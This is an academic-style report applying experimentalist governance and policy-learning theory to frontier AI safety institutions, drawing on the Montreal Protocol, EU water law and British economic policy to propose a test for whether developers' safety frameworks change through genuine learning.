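# Experimentalist governance and policy learning applied to frontier AI safety

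## The experimentalist cycle and the frontier AI institutions it might describe

Experimentalist governance is a theory of rule-making for situations where nobody yet knows which rules would work. A central body and several local ones agree on a broad aim, which the local bodies pursue in their own ways. The local bodies compare their results, and then all of the bodies revise both their plans and the aim. Charles Sabel, a professor of law and social science at Columbia University, has developed the theory with various co-authors since the 1990s, first for American public services and later for the European Union (EU) and international treaties.

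Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is a natural place to try the theory. Developers and governments say they want to prevent these models from causing severe harm, but they do not know which tests and safeguards will do so. Since 2023 they have set up institutions that might help them find out: safety frameworks that developers write for themselves, government institutes that test models, and an EU code of practice. The theory offers a way to tell whether these institutions together form a learning process or are useful but unconnected parts.

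### Where the theory comes from

Experimentalist governance has its philosophical roots in American pragmatism, the school of Charles Sanders Peirce, John Dewey and George Herbert Mead. Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, take from the pragmatists the idea that means and ends determine each other. Trying to reach a goal changes how people understand it, which then changes what counts as a way of reaching it. Dewey thought art showed this most clearly, since a painter keeps rethinking the picture while painting it. For the pragmatists, doubt is the surprise people feel when a particular expectation fails, and it prompts them to look for a remedy. They look together, because people learn what their own projects amount to partly from how others react to them.

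A more immediate model came from manufacturing. Firms in Japan, and then elsewhere, found ways to design products when markets moved too fast for anyone to fix a plan in advance. They began with benchmarking, an exacting survey of products and processes better than their own but still within reach. Separate units, each responsible for one component, then proposed changes to the provisional design and adjusted to the changes others proposed. Once production began, the firms responded to breakdowns by searching for the errors behind them. Dorf and Sabel call this arrangement "learning by monitoring". The term implies that the information independent units exchange to improve a joint design also lets each of them see whether the others are failing or cheating, a claim that recurs throughout the later work.

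Sabel had carried this thinking into politics a year earlier, with the philosopher Joshua Cohen. Cohen and Sabel (1997), in *Directly‐Deliberative Polyarchy*, pointed to community policing, in which officers return to fixed beats and talk regularly with organised residents, and to schools that teachers and parents help to run. Arrangements of this sort invite an old objection, that local self-government turns parochial. The answer that Cohen and Sabel give is comparison. Citizens decide for themselves, but they have to examine their choices in the light of what others with similar problems in comparable places have tried. (They borrow the word "polyarchy" from the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom it meant electoral democracy with the usual freedoms. In the later theory it stands for a spread of power in which no single actor can impose its preferred solution.)

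Dorf and Sabel then drew up a national version. Congress would authorise and pay for local experiments on condition that the experimenters publicly declare their goals, propose measures of their progress and refine those measures in exchanges with one another. A court hearing a complaint about one locality could look at working alternatives in another. Tushnet (2012), in *Reflections on Democratic Experimentalism in the Progressive Tradition*, traces the idea to the Progressive-era belief in an administrative state guided by expert judgement, and sees it as a response to that state's ossification.

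The EU supplied the main body of cases. In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) argued that European rule-making had become experimentalist between the mid-1980s and 2000, in fields as different as telecommunications, drug authorisation and employment policy, although this could not have been inferred from the treaties. (The paper was published as a journal article in 2008, the date most later writers give.) It turned the theory from a proposal into a description of existing institutions. However, Sabel and Zeitlin described the institutions as their designers meant them to work, and said openly that the available evidence did not allow a full judgement of how effective they were.

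### Ignorance and uncertainty

A central authority can face either ignorance or uncertainty, and the two call for different remedies. Under ignorance, local actors know the answer but the centre does not. A ministry that does not know how many buses a town needs can ask the town or let it decide. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the answer, including the local actors. Delegation then helps much less, because each town is guessing, and a town on its own has trouble telling whether a good year was due to its policy or to luck. Dorf and Sabel argue that national measures rarely suit local conditions, but also that localities in isolation cannot properly explore and evaluate even their most promising options.

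Experimentalism is a response to uncertainty. *Experimentalist governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2012) describes situations in which policy-makers cannot fix precise goals or methods beforehand and have to discover them while solving the problem. Sabel gives an example in Barbera and Sabel's interview *Fixing the Climate* (2023). A regulator who wants an industry to switch to cleaner technology does not know which targets are both feasible and demanding, and even the industry's most capable firms are not sure. Questioning the firms harder would not help, because nobody has worked out the answer yet. Sabel and Zeitlin therefore require two conditions for the theory to apply, polyarchy and strategic uncertainty, the latter meaning that the actors recognize they do not know how to reach their declared goals.

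Frontier AI plausibly involves both kinds of not knowing. A developer knows how it trained a model and what its internal tests found. A government may not, but disclosure would cure that ignorance. The developer itself may not know whether a given set of safeguards would hold for a much more capable model. In that case, disclosure would show the government only how much the developer understands.

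### Four functions, or five steps

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, break the cycle into four functions:

1. The centre and the local units, together with outside stakeholders, provisionally set framework goals and the measures for judging progress towards them. A framework goal is an open-ended aim, such as clean rivers. A local unit is the body that carries it out, for instance a member state of the EU.
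2. The local units have broad discretion to pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return they report regularly on how they are doing and submit to peer review, in which others who pursue the same ends by different means compare results and can demand reasons. (This has nothing to do with the refereeing of academic papers.)
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and their own decision-making procedures in response to the review.

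European water law shows how this works in practice. In 2000 the EU replaced seven detailed directives from the 1970s with the Water Framework Directive, which required member states to achieve "good" water status by 2015 but deliberately left "good" undefined. National water officials and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then created the Common Implementation Strategy, a forum that the directive had not formally envisaged. Its working groups drew on existing national practice to write guidance on indicators and threshold values. Member states reported on their plans and monitoring programmes, and the Commission surveyed the plans and issued progress reports that drew on common benchmarks. The guidance stayed open to updating, and officials could make parts of it binding, so member states worked out what their goal meant while they were pursuing it.

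De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, applied the scheme internationally and divided it into five steps. First, stakeholders who broadly share a sense of a common problem discuss it. They then agree on a framework with open-ended goals. Actors with local knowledge carry out those goals with considerable discretion. These actors provide continuous feedback, including reporting and peer review of outcomes. Finally, the participants routinely re-evaluate goals and practices, and revise them where the review gives reason to. The main addition to the four functions is a separate step for the discussion in which the problem is first described, so it matters who takes part in that discussion.

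De Burca and colleagues require all five steps to be present, so an arrangement with only four does not qualify. This strictness is understandable. Local discretion without reports is plain delegation. If nobody compares the reports, each unit learns little beyond what it already knew, and if the comparison cannot lead to changes in the goals, mistakes in the goals are never corrected. De Burca and colleagues also call their scheme an ideal type in Max Weber's sense, a pure model that real cases approximate and perhaps none fully matches. This is compatible with requiring all five steps, but they provide no measure of how much of a step is enough. For example, an annual meeting at which officials show each other slides might or might not count as peer review. Anyone who applies the theory has to make that judgement case by case and defend it.

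Like experimentalism, adaptive management, a school of environmental policy, tells officials to learn from implementation, but De Burca and colleagues argue that its proponents treat learning as disembodied and do not explain who must organise it. Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries also emphasise local knowledge, but in her successful cases the centre almost disappears and much of the knowledge remains tacit. Experimentalists keep a centre that pools information from the local units and organises comparison among them. The units must explain their choices to the centre and to each other.

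Sabel and Zeitlin insist that the four elements are functions and that no fixed set of institutions has to perform them. One institution may perform several. A formal peer review exercise, for example, can compare how well different national approaches work, give civil society groups a chance to hold their governments to account, reveal where officials lack capacity and help to redefine the common objective. Several bodies may also share a single function. In the European cases, the centre might be a forum of regulators, a networked agency or a process of coordinated national plans.

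To find out whether frontier AI has peer review, one therefore has to look at what people do with the results, because the presence or absence of an office with that name does not settle the question. However, a sufficiently generous reader could find some trace of every function almost anywhere. The main protection against this is the requirement that all the steps be present and that each feed the next.

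### Accountability without a fixed rule

Most ideas of public accountability follow the principal-agent model. A principal, such as a legislature, sets a goal, delegates the work to an agent, such as a ministry, and later checks whether the agent did as instructed. This works only if the principal knows what it wants precisely enough to give instructions and to recognise whether the agent has followed them. Sabel and Zeitlin call it the open secret of administrative law that very often nobody has such precise knowledge. If people have to learn what problem they are solving while solving it, there is no stable instruction to check the agent's conduct against, and it even becomes unclear who is the principal and who is the agent.

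They develop the alternative from a model of EU policy implementation by Nicolaides and colleagues, who set out to apply the principal-agent framework to the EU and found that it needed two adjustments. The EU has many agents, one national administration for each member state, and only a provisional idea of its own goals. In the ordinary model, an agent that departs from its instructions is drifting, and the principal tries to limit the drift. In the adjusted model, a departure, even a self-interested one, sometimes reveals an option that the principal had overlooked and prefers to everything it had considered. The principal must therefore tolerate some drift to discover such options, but tolerating all of it would leave no one accountable.

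The solution is to leave agents their discretion but require them to justify how they use it. In the version that Sabel and Zeitlin adopt, an agent must show how it took account of the effects of its decisions on others, explain those decisions sufficiently, and be open to challenge in court and preferably to periodic review by peers, since only peers know enough to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Sabel and Zeitlin call the result dynamic accountability: actors answer to their peers for how well they explored and justified their choices, rather than for following a rule. For example, a water authority that chooses an unusual indicator of river health must explain why it preferred that indicator to the ones its neighbours use, whereas under a fixed rule it would only have to show that the law permits it. If the explanation is good enough, the neighbours may change their own indicators.

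Advocates of this kind of accountability acknowledge its weaknesses. Sabel and Zeitlin accept that peer review on its own can fail because participants may take part only superficially or embellish the information they provide. This is one reason the theory also relies on a penalty default, an outcome that all parties dislike and that follows if they do not cooperate. De Burca and colleagues add that reviewers may soften their criticism in return for access to decision-makers. This risk would be especially high in a small field where reviewers depend on those they review for access or future work.

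### The Montreal Protocol as a full turn of the cycle

De Burca and colleagues chose the Montreal Protocol as their worked example. Governments agreed to this treaty in 1987, after more than a decade of contentious debate, to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons and halons, chemicals then common in refrigerators, solvents and fire extinguishers. It came into force in 1989. The parties agreed that these substances threatened the ozone layer, but disagreed about how large the risk was and whether industry could find substitutes.

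They knew less than people now tend to remember. Sabel points out in the interview with Barbera that scientists in the late 1980s understood some of the key reactions over Antarctica but not others, particularly those at the edges of very cold stratospheric clouds in winter and early spring, so estimates of the human contribution to the damage varied. Experts at the time expected that, with best efforts, industry could find working substitutes for about half of the products concerned.

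The parties nevertheless fixed an initial schedule for reducing and eliminating the substances, with exceptions for "essential" uses that had no substitute. They committed to reassessing the control measures every four years using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Each party would report its annual production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals and allow verification. Developing countries whose consumption per head was below a threshold could defer the controls, and rich countries financed a multilateral fund to help them. The initial framework goal therefore consisted of a firm direction and a provisional timetable with a scheduled review.

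Much of the local work fell to Technical Options Committees, which the treaty's architects had foreseen only vaguely, if at all. Each committee covered one sector, such as solvents or refrigerants, under a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Formal membership was limited to representatives of user industries and groups, regulators and standard-setters, to reduce the risk of capture. Working groups of users and producers visited plants that had tried processes without ozone-depleting substances, looked for ways to cut use and leakage through better logistics, ran pilot projects with new substances and wrote regular progress reports. In developing countries, national ozone units drew up their own sector-by-sector phase-out plans.

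The panel reviewed the committees' work, and the parties reviewed the panel's at their four-yearly assessment. The central secretariat was tiny, with six to eight programme officers by one count that De Burca and colleagues cite. It had little power to direct anyone and mainly pooled information, which is the centre's job in the theory.

Exemptions show how the cycle closes, with experience leading to revised rules. When users in a sector could not find a substitute, the committee could authorise an exemption or extend the timetable. A fixed rule without exemptions would have forced a choice between punishing firms for failing to do the impossible and quietly ignoring the breach. An exemption that experts grant after examining the alternatives relieves the user and also shows others where substitutes are still needed. The parties could also tighten the rules by bringing new substances under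 control through a lighter amendment procedure. When the early arrangements overburdened both the developing countries and the multilateral fund, the participants built a more comprehensive system during the 1990s, which required countries seeking support to first prepare a national regulatory framework and detailed sector plans.

The broad aim of protecting the ozone layer never changed, but the participants revised which substances it covered, by when, and with what exceptions. Revision of goals in the experimentalist sense can therefore be quite modest, though it has to change the shared commitments and not only one participant's own plan.

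Diplomatic Courier's *Governance for a Healthy Economy* describes the ozone layer as on course to full recovery, and Sabel and Victor (2022), in *Fixing the Climate*, count the Montreal Protocol among the iconic successes of experimentalist problem-solving. The rival explanation is that the protocol succeeded because the science was mature, substitutes were close at hand, and the targets were precise and legally binding. Sabel's evidence on the state of knowledge in 1987 weakens the first two parts of that explanation. It does less to weaken the third, because the targets were binding and backed in the early phases by threats of trade sanctions. A single success cannot show how much of the credit belongs to the committees and how much to this pressure. De Burca and colleagues say they are not evaluating whether experimentalist regimes succeed or fail. The case is best read as showing that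 all five steps can operate together in one international regime, under real scientific doubt and with companies taking part.

### Frontier AI's candidates for the five steps

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Typically, if tests show that a model can, for example, substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

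AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and other governments followed. In November 2024 a group of governments linked their institutes in an international network. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

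The Code of Practice is a voluntary document through which providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the European Commission published the final text in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the few providers whose models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers who sign it commit to writing a safety framework and reporting on their models to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models.

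None of the works on experimentalism described so far deals with AI. The pairing below is therefore this report's reconstruction, not one proposed by Sabel and his co-authors. It puts developers in the place that member states occupy in the European cases.

| Step of the cycle | Candidate in frontier AI | What people would have to be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of a shared problem | The Bletchley and Seoul summits; the drafting of the Code | Hearing those who have relevant knowledge, including people outside companies and governments |
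| Framework goal | The Seoul commitments; the Code's safety and security chapter | Agreeing on an open-ended aim together with measures of progress |
| Local discretion | Developers' safety frameworks | Pursuing that common aim by different routes |
| Reporting and peer review | Institutes' tests; model reports to the AI Office | Comparing results across developers and demanding reasons |
| Revision | New versions of safety frameworks; review of the Code | Changing plans and shared goals because of what the comparison turned up |

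Every row has a candidate, which would not be true in many policy fields, but some candidates fit the cycle poorly. The first safety frameworks came before any shared goal, so the third step preceded the second. This order can still lead to an experimentalist regime if a common framework later forms around the private efforts and begins to constrain them. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) describe one route in which private bodies go first because governments are deadlocked, as the Forest Stewardship Council did in the early 1990s with its standards for sustainable forestry.

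The government institutes are harder to fit into the theory, in which peers work on the same problem and understand each other's explanations because they have faced the same choices. Institute staff test frontier models but do not have to decide whether to release one. They may still know enough to judge a developer's reasons, and they see models from several companies, which rival developers ordinarily do not. But perhaps only rival developers could judge those reasons properly, in which case they would need to see results that they now have a commercial interest in keeping from each other.

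The links between the rows also matter. Suppose an institute's testers find a way around one developer's safeguard, and the developer repairs it and amends its own framework. In the Montreal system, such a discovery would have gone to a committee, then to users and producers elsewhere in the sector, and at the next assessment to the parties who set the controls. The cycle's fit with frontier AI depends ultimately on whether anything comparable happens to the finding there, and on who would be responsible for making sure it does.

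## What counts as policy learning

Learning is only one of many reasons institutions change their rules. A developer might loosen its safety framework because new tests showed that a danger was smaller than it had feared, or because a competitor had just released a model without the same safeguards. The revised framework could be identical in both cases. Finding out whether the experimentalist cycle works in frontier AI therefore requires a definition of learning that excludes some real rule changes.

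*Systematizing Policy Learning* (Dunlop and Radaelli 2013) defines learning as the updating of beliefs about policy through experience (often of failure), analysis of evidence or dealings with other people. The definition is meant to be minimal so that it fits a large literature. A test for policy learning needs a narrower definition: a change in beliefs about policy that results from experience or evidence, and that an observer can distinguish from a change due to pressure or interest. The last condition is the hardest to check, because people who give in to pressure often say that they have learned something.

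### Puzzling and powering

The contrast between learning and pressure goes back to Hugh Heclo's 1974 study of social policy in Britain and Sweden. Many political scientists explained policy by the relative strength of the groups that wanted it. Heclo thought this left out much of what governments do, since officials often do not know how to solve a problem and have to work it out. He wrote that governments "puzzle" as well as "power", and that policy-making is a form of "collective puzzlement on society's behalf". Later writers took from his work the idea that experts inside the state respond to the results of past policy and largely ignore outside demands.

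Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, tested this picture on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. The case should have favoured it, because macroeconomics is technical and the British civil service was unusually closed. Hall defines social learning as a deliberate attempt to change a policy's goals or methods in response to past results or new information. He distinguishes three orders of change. A first-order change alters the settings of a policy instrument, such as the amount of a pension. A second-order change alters the instrument, such as the pension itself. A third-order change alters the goal, such as relieving poverty among the elderly, and brings new instruments and settings with it.

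Changes of setting happened at least once a year, when Treasury officials adjusted the budget in light of forecasts and recent results. Changes of instrument were rarer. One was the introduction of cash limits for departments, which until then had planned their spending in volumes of goods and services. Treasury officials had devised the limits before the Labour government took office in 1974 and tried them first on public building programmes. They extended them in 1976, after public spending in 1974–75 came out £4.9 billion higher than published plans or announced changes could explain. In these cases Hall found roughly what Heclo's followers would expect, with officials leading the changes in reaction to the failings of existing policy.

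The change of goals happened differently. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which the Keynesian economics then guiding the Treasury could neither fully anticipate nor explain. Governments tried ad hoc remedies, such as agreements with the trade unions to hold down wages, but these failed. The Treasury lost its near-monopoly on economic advice as newspapers and financial firms joined the debate. Margaret Thatcher adopted monetarism, a rival theory centred on controlling the money supply, and after she won the 1979 election her government put low inflation ahead of low unemployment. The vast majority of government economists were still almost as Keynesian in 1979 as in 1970. Thatcher filled the key cabinet committees with monetarists, appointed an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser, and promoted sympathetic or pliable civil servants.

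Hall still counts this as social learning, because those involved wanted to solve Britain's problems as well as win votes, and he concludes that powering and puzzling often go together. That is reasonable as history, but it makes the concept very hard to refute. If an election can bring about learning as long as the winners also cared about solving the problem, nearly all policy changes will qualify. The case also looks weaker if learning means updating beliefs. Many who held the old belief kept it but lost their influence, so policy changed partly because different people were making it. An AI developer's policy could change in a similar way if its safety staff left and their successors wrote a looser framework.

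Hall also found that the changes of settings and instruments did not add up to the change of goals, which needed a crisis and a political contest. This is a difficulty for experimentalism, which relies on routine comparison to revise goals as well as plans. Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, found similar statistical distributions of budget changes at three levels of aggregation, and suggests that a single process may lie behind all three of Hall's orders. However, budgets are a rough stand-in for goals. A better answer is that experimentalists usually have smaller revisions in mind. The broad aim of the Montreal Protocol, for example, never changed, and Hall would probably classify most of what the parties did revise as settings or instruments.

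The organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön make a similar distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room falls below 20 degrees is doing single-loop learning, because it corrects an error against a fixed standard. Asking whether 20 degrees is the right temperature is double-loop learning. A developer that repairs a safeguard after a tester gets round it has done single-loop learning, and it begins double-loop learning if it asks whether it has been guarding against the right dangers. Argyris and Schön thought organisations were much worse at double-loop learning, partly because questioning a goal threatens the people who set it.

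### Who learns, and from whom

By the early 1990s, scholars used "learning" to mean so many things that Colin Bennett and Michael Howlett, in a 1992 review, proposed asking of each account who learns, what they learn and to what effect. Officials may learn about their own procedures and reorganise a department. A wider network of specialists may learn about policy instruments and change a programme. A policy community, including people outside government, may learn to understand the problem differently and change its goals. These questions are useful when someone claims that "the field" has learned something about AI safety, because answering them requires naming the people whose beliefs changed and the rule that changed as a result.

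Dunlop and Radaelli later sorted the literature again. They began with 833 articles, kept 86, and found eleven approaches to learning, which they reduced to four modes using two variables. One is how tractable the problem is. The other, which they call certification, is whether the learners recognise somebody as a legitimate teacher.

| | Learners recognise a teacher | Learners recognise no teacher |
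|---|---|---|
| Problem hard to solve | Expert-led: a community of specialists tells policy-makers what is at stake and what to do | Reflexive: participants work out the problem together, and their preferences may change |
| Problem tractable | Hierarchical: courts, rules or superiors teach people what to do | Bargaining: participants pursue fixed preferences and learn as a by-product |

*Learning in Political Analysis* (2023) recounts how the modes of policy learning were developed into a theory of the whole policy process. Each mode can fail in its own way. According to *The Lessons of Policy Learning* (Policy & Politics, 2018), bargaining stops when the winners are always the same, and hierarchy does not produce efficient compliance unless those at the top know exactly which solution to enforce. Experimentalists similarly argue that central direction is unsuitable under strategic uncertainty.

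Dunlop and Radaelli did not apply their modes to AI, but on their variables frontier AI belongs in the upper row, since nobody yet knows how to make much more capable models safe. It is harder to say whether anyone counts as a teacher. Learning would be expert-led if developers accepted the judgement of a government testing institute as authoritative, and reflexive if they regarded the institute as one participant among several. Reflexive learning is closer to what experimentalists mean by peer review.

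### Designing institutions to cause learning

Most of these authors look back at a change of policy and ask whether learning explains it. Experimentalists try to arrange institutions so that learning will happen. They expect that local units will see from comparisons when others are doing better, and that people who have to give reasons will state beliefs that others can challenge. Scheduled revision ensures that somebody has the authority to act on the outcome. The difference is one of emphasis, since Dunlop and Radaelli also suggest that policy designers could use their typology to move people from one mode of learning to another. Scholars of learning have not settled whether such design works. In a call for workshop papers, the International Public Policy Association (IPPA) lists as an open question whether anyone can design the policy process so that learning takes place in desirable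 ways.

Dunlop and Radaelli place experimentalism within the reflexive mode, as a variant in which participants choose the means to a goal that somebody else has set. This fits only half of the cycle described by Sabel and Zeitlin, in which participants also revise the goal. Dunlop and Radaelli's more damaging observation is that the experimentalist literature treats learning as a broad category, almost a synonym for a mode of governance. If reporting, peer review and revision are learning by definition, then any regime that has them has learned, even if its members' beliefs have not changed. It is better to treat the cycle as a possible cause of learning, and learning itself as a change in beliefs.

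A working cycle would at least make that effect easier to detect, because regular reports document results and people who must justify themselves to peers leave a record of what they believed and why. However, many experimentalist regimes also rely on a penalty default, so they create pressure by design. A developer may join a peer review only because it fears a stricter law and still learn from the review. The pressure matters to the diagnosis mainly when it determines what the developer concludes, rather than just why it took part.

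### How learning fails

Learning can go wrong even when everyone involved is trying to learn, as it did in one of Hall's British cases. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced direct limits on bank lending with a system that relied on interest rates. Its officials had found the old controls unworkable, and had concluded from a long series of studies that the demand for money was stable enough for the new system. That conclusion was wrong. The broad money supply rose by 60 per cent in 1972–73, and the authorities went back to direct limits. By Hall's definition the Bank had still learned. He accepts in a footnote, quoted in the glossary entry *Social Learning*, that governments may learn the "wrong" lessons, just as children may pick up bad habits.

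Superstitious learning, which the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen described in the 1970s, happens when people draw a confident lesson from a result their actions had little to do with. This error is easy to make when disasters are rare. A developer that installs a new monitoring system and then has a year without a serious incident may conclude that the system works, even if nobody tried the kinds of misuse it was meant to catch.

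In blocked learning, somebody draws a sound lesson but the organisation does not change. March and Olsen distinguished two ways this happens. An employee may change her mind but have a job that leaves her no room to act on it, or she may act but the organisation carries on as before. From outside, both cases look the same as one in which nobody noticed anything.

Dunlop and Radaelli also describe failures that are easy to mistake for success. Policy-makers may consult experts only to justify a preference they already hold. People who must meet an external standard may learn the wrong thing, which is how to get round it. A developer that discovered how to keep its models' scores just below a threshold would have learned, in the sense of updating its beliefs on good evidence, but its models would be no safer.

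### A test in four parts

None of these authors offers a checklist for deciding whether a particular change was learning, but one can assemble it from their work. Learning requires:

1. An observed result. Somebody ran a test or trial, or recorded an incident, before the rule changed, and the outcome could have been different.
2. A changed belief. Identifiable people believed one thing before the result and another after it, and they connect the change to the result.
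3. A changed rule. A setting, instrument or goal then moved in the direction that the new belief implies.
4. A rival explanation ruled out. Pressure, self-interest or a change of staff would not have produced the same revision at about the same time.

The third part of the test goes beyond the definition, since beliefs can change while rules stay the same. It is included because an experimentalist cycle has to end in revision and outsiders can rarely see beliefs that never reach a document. The test therefore misses cases where people learn from a trial that the existing rule is right and properly keep it, so a recorded decision to keep a rule after examining evidence against it deserves separate mention. The test also doesn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones, and the Bank of England would probably pass it.

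An investigator can rule out rival explanations only to a degree. Dunlop and Radaelli's *Policy Learning in Comparative Policy Analysis* relates learning to deterministic, probabilistic and set-theoretic approaches to causation. A probabilistic claim, that evidence makes revision more likely, would ideally rest on many comparable cases. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an investigator must rely mostly on timing, documents and small-scale comparisons.

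In an imaginary case, a developer's framework requires expensive extra security for any model that scores above 60 per cent on a written exam about laboratory work with viruses. This figure is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. In April the developer asks 100 students to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that call for the same skills. Half can use a model that scores 65 per cent on the exam, and half have only a search engine. The two groups succeed about equally often. In June the developer raises the threshold to 80 per cent.

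The first three parts of the test are fairly easy to check. The trial is an observed result. A January memo states that staff take a score of 60 per cent as a sign that a model could help a beginner, and a May memo cites the trial as the reason they no longer do. The rule has changed accordingly, but only in its setting; replacing the exam with laboratory trials would have been a change of instrument. The staff may still be mistaken, since a trial with 50 people in each group could easily miss a modest effect.

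The developer may instead have raised the threshold only because its next model scored 70 per cent in May, and the old threshold would have made releasing that model slower and more expensive. The case for learning would be much stronger if the developer had written down before the trial what it would do after each possible result, including lowering the threshold, and if outside scientists with nothing to gain interpreted the data in the same way. It would be weaker if the developer had commissioned the trial only after seeing the new model's score, or if competitors that had run no trial raised their thresholds in the same month. Without any such evidence, nobody has shown that learning occurred. A developer that tightened its threshold at its own expense would need less evidence to show learning, because commercial interest would not readily explain the change.

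### Academic work on learning in AI regulation

Scholars have begun to write about learning in AI regulation, mostly under the EU's AI Act. They describe where learning could occur and what might support it, but none of the works below tests whether developers have revised their safety frameworks because they learned something.

Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act should serve first as a framework for learning which technical, organisational and legal measures are appropriate. The Act extends European product-safety law to fundamental rights, for which engineers have few established tests, and relies on authorities organised by sector to regulate a general-purpose technology. In Ireland, ten agencies and departments oversee the product laws linked to the Act, and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights.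 Lewis and colleagues map the "arenas" in which such authorities, companies and affected people could learn from one another, and recommend open data practices to speed this up. Their map addresses Bennett and Howlett's question of who learns by identifying possible participants and channels, but it provides no evidence that any participants have changed their views.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) models how what one company learns might lead to changes in the law. The bathtub is a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman, in which large-scale conditions affect individuals, whose actions add up to new large-scale conditions. *Learning in the bath-tub*, a 2017 article by Dunlop and Radaelli, had already used it to relate individual learning to policy change. Applied to the AI Act, the diagram shows the law putting pressure on companies,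 which adjust their practices and produce evidence. Intermediate bodies such as national authorities and the AI Office collect this evidence, and the European Commission can use it to amend the rules. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also claim that learning requires a moderate amount of legal uncertainty. If the law settled in advance what counts as adequate robustness, companies and regulators would have no reason to work it out together. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much uncertainty helps or when it merely delays compliance.

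They give particular attention to regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests an AI system with a regulator's supervision and advice. At the end, the participants write a report that other authorities may use. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes technical sandboxes as a "micro-foundation" for evidence that can move upwards through the system. MARLA stands for map, assess, report, learn and adapt, the five stages of a cycle the paper proposes for the Act. The paper also remarks that the Act's combination of sandboxes, incident reports and market surveillance resembles experimentalist governance, and that codes of practice and similar instruments allow provisional norms to be revised using evidence from decentralised implementation. These remarks are brief because the paper is about something else, and it does not go through the experimentalist cycle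 step by step.

The paper's two pilot cases each contain an observed result and something like a changed belief, but neither includes a revision that would bind others. At a bank in Luxembourg, customer-service staff wrote more than a hundred challenges to check a chatbot for bias, and researchers ran the tests. They found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter refused some requests from members of certain communities while accepting equivalent requests from others. The bank decided to adjust the chatbot, but the lesson did not spread beyond the bank. In the other pilot, an Italian start-up in a trial sandbox had to bear all the computing costs of large-scale testing, which limited how much it could test. The organisers would pass this observation to the AI Office, but the paper reports no resulting change to any shared rule.

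Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their cases do not show that using MARLA improved the outcome; showing that would require a controlled comparison. They also cite Hilary Allen's 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to the participating firms led to better regulation overall. This evidence applies even less to frontier developers, because sandboxes of the kind the paper describes exclude general-purpose models, whose providers the AI Office supervises directly. Frontier AI therefore largely lacks the national authorities that gather and compare local experience in the rest of the system, and the paper leaves open whether anything can replace them.

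Proposals for adaptive governance start from the speed of the technology. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) contrast traditional regulation, which they consider slow, static and confined to a few actors, with an adaptive kind that is fast, dynamic and open to many. One of their examples is the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation for identifying models with systemic risk. They object that better algorithms could make this figure obsolete and that the Act has no provision for updating it. They are right about algorithms, but the Act does empower the Commission to amend the threshold. More generally, rules can be adaptive, in the sense of being flexible, without anyone learning. A regulator could change a threshold every month in response to lobbying while nobody's beliefs about the danger changed.

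Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, come closest to offering a test that a government could fail. Their "revision test" separates real changes in how institutions respond from restatements of old commitments, and their "feedback condition" concerns whether decision-makers have any channel for feedback on AI's public consequences. Both belong to a framework based on planning and policy theory, which they evaluated in North Carolina using interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and a reading of 49 governance documents from 19 American states. The revision test would also be useful for developers' frameworks, where a new version may reword a promise without altering it. But it was designed for governments' own use of AI, and it covers only the third part of the test above, so a developer's framework that changed substantially under commercial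 pressure could pass it.

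## Setting shared goals and measures of progress

People can learn from experience only if they know what they were trying to achieve and can tell whether they are getting closer. The framework goal serves this purpose in the experimentalist cycle. It must be open enough for local units to try different approaches, and it needs measures that make their results comparable. If two countries both want clean rivers, but one counts fish and the other measures nitrates, both may report progress every year, but neither will learn whose policy works better.

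Sabel and Zeitlin leave the goal open so that local units have enough freedom in carrying out a framework rule to propose changes to it. If the centre specified the goal in full, they would have little to propose. Agreement on the goal is also provisional. Participants need enough consensus to make urgent decisions, and their remaining differences are the starting point for further debate. The centre and local units also have to choose the measures together, because the centre would be guessing about local conditions if it chose alone, and nobody could compare the results if each unit chose its own.

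### How Europe worked out what "good" water meant

The European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament negotiated the Water Framework Directive for years, with industry groups and environmental organisations heavily involved. The negotiators agreed that "good" water status had both an ecological and a chemical component, but they still left it undefined.

The rest was left to the Common Implementation Strategy, which the national officials in charge of water policy, the Water Directors, devised in 2001 to help each other apply the directive and to avoid incompatible national practices. A coordination group of national representatives, chaired by the Commission, reviewed the guidance that the working groups drafted, and the Water Directors met twice a year to steer the process. The Commission used the resulting benchmarks in its own reports, so the officials who had to reach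 the goal had helped to write the benchmarks that the Commission applied to them.

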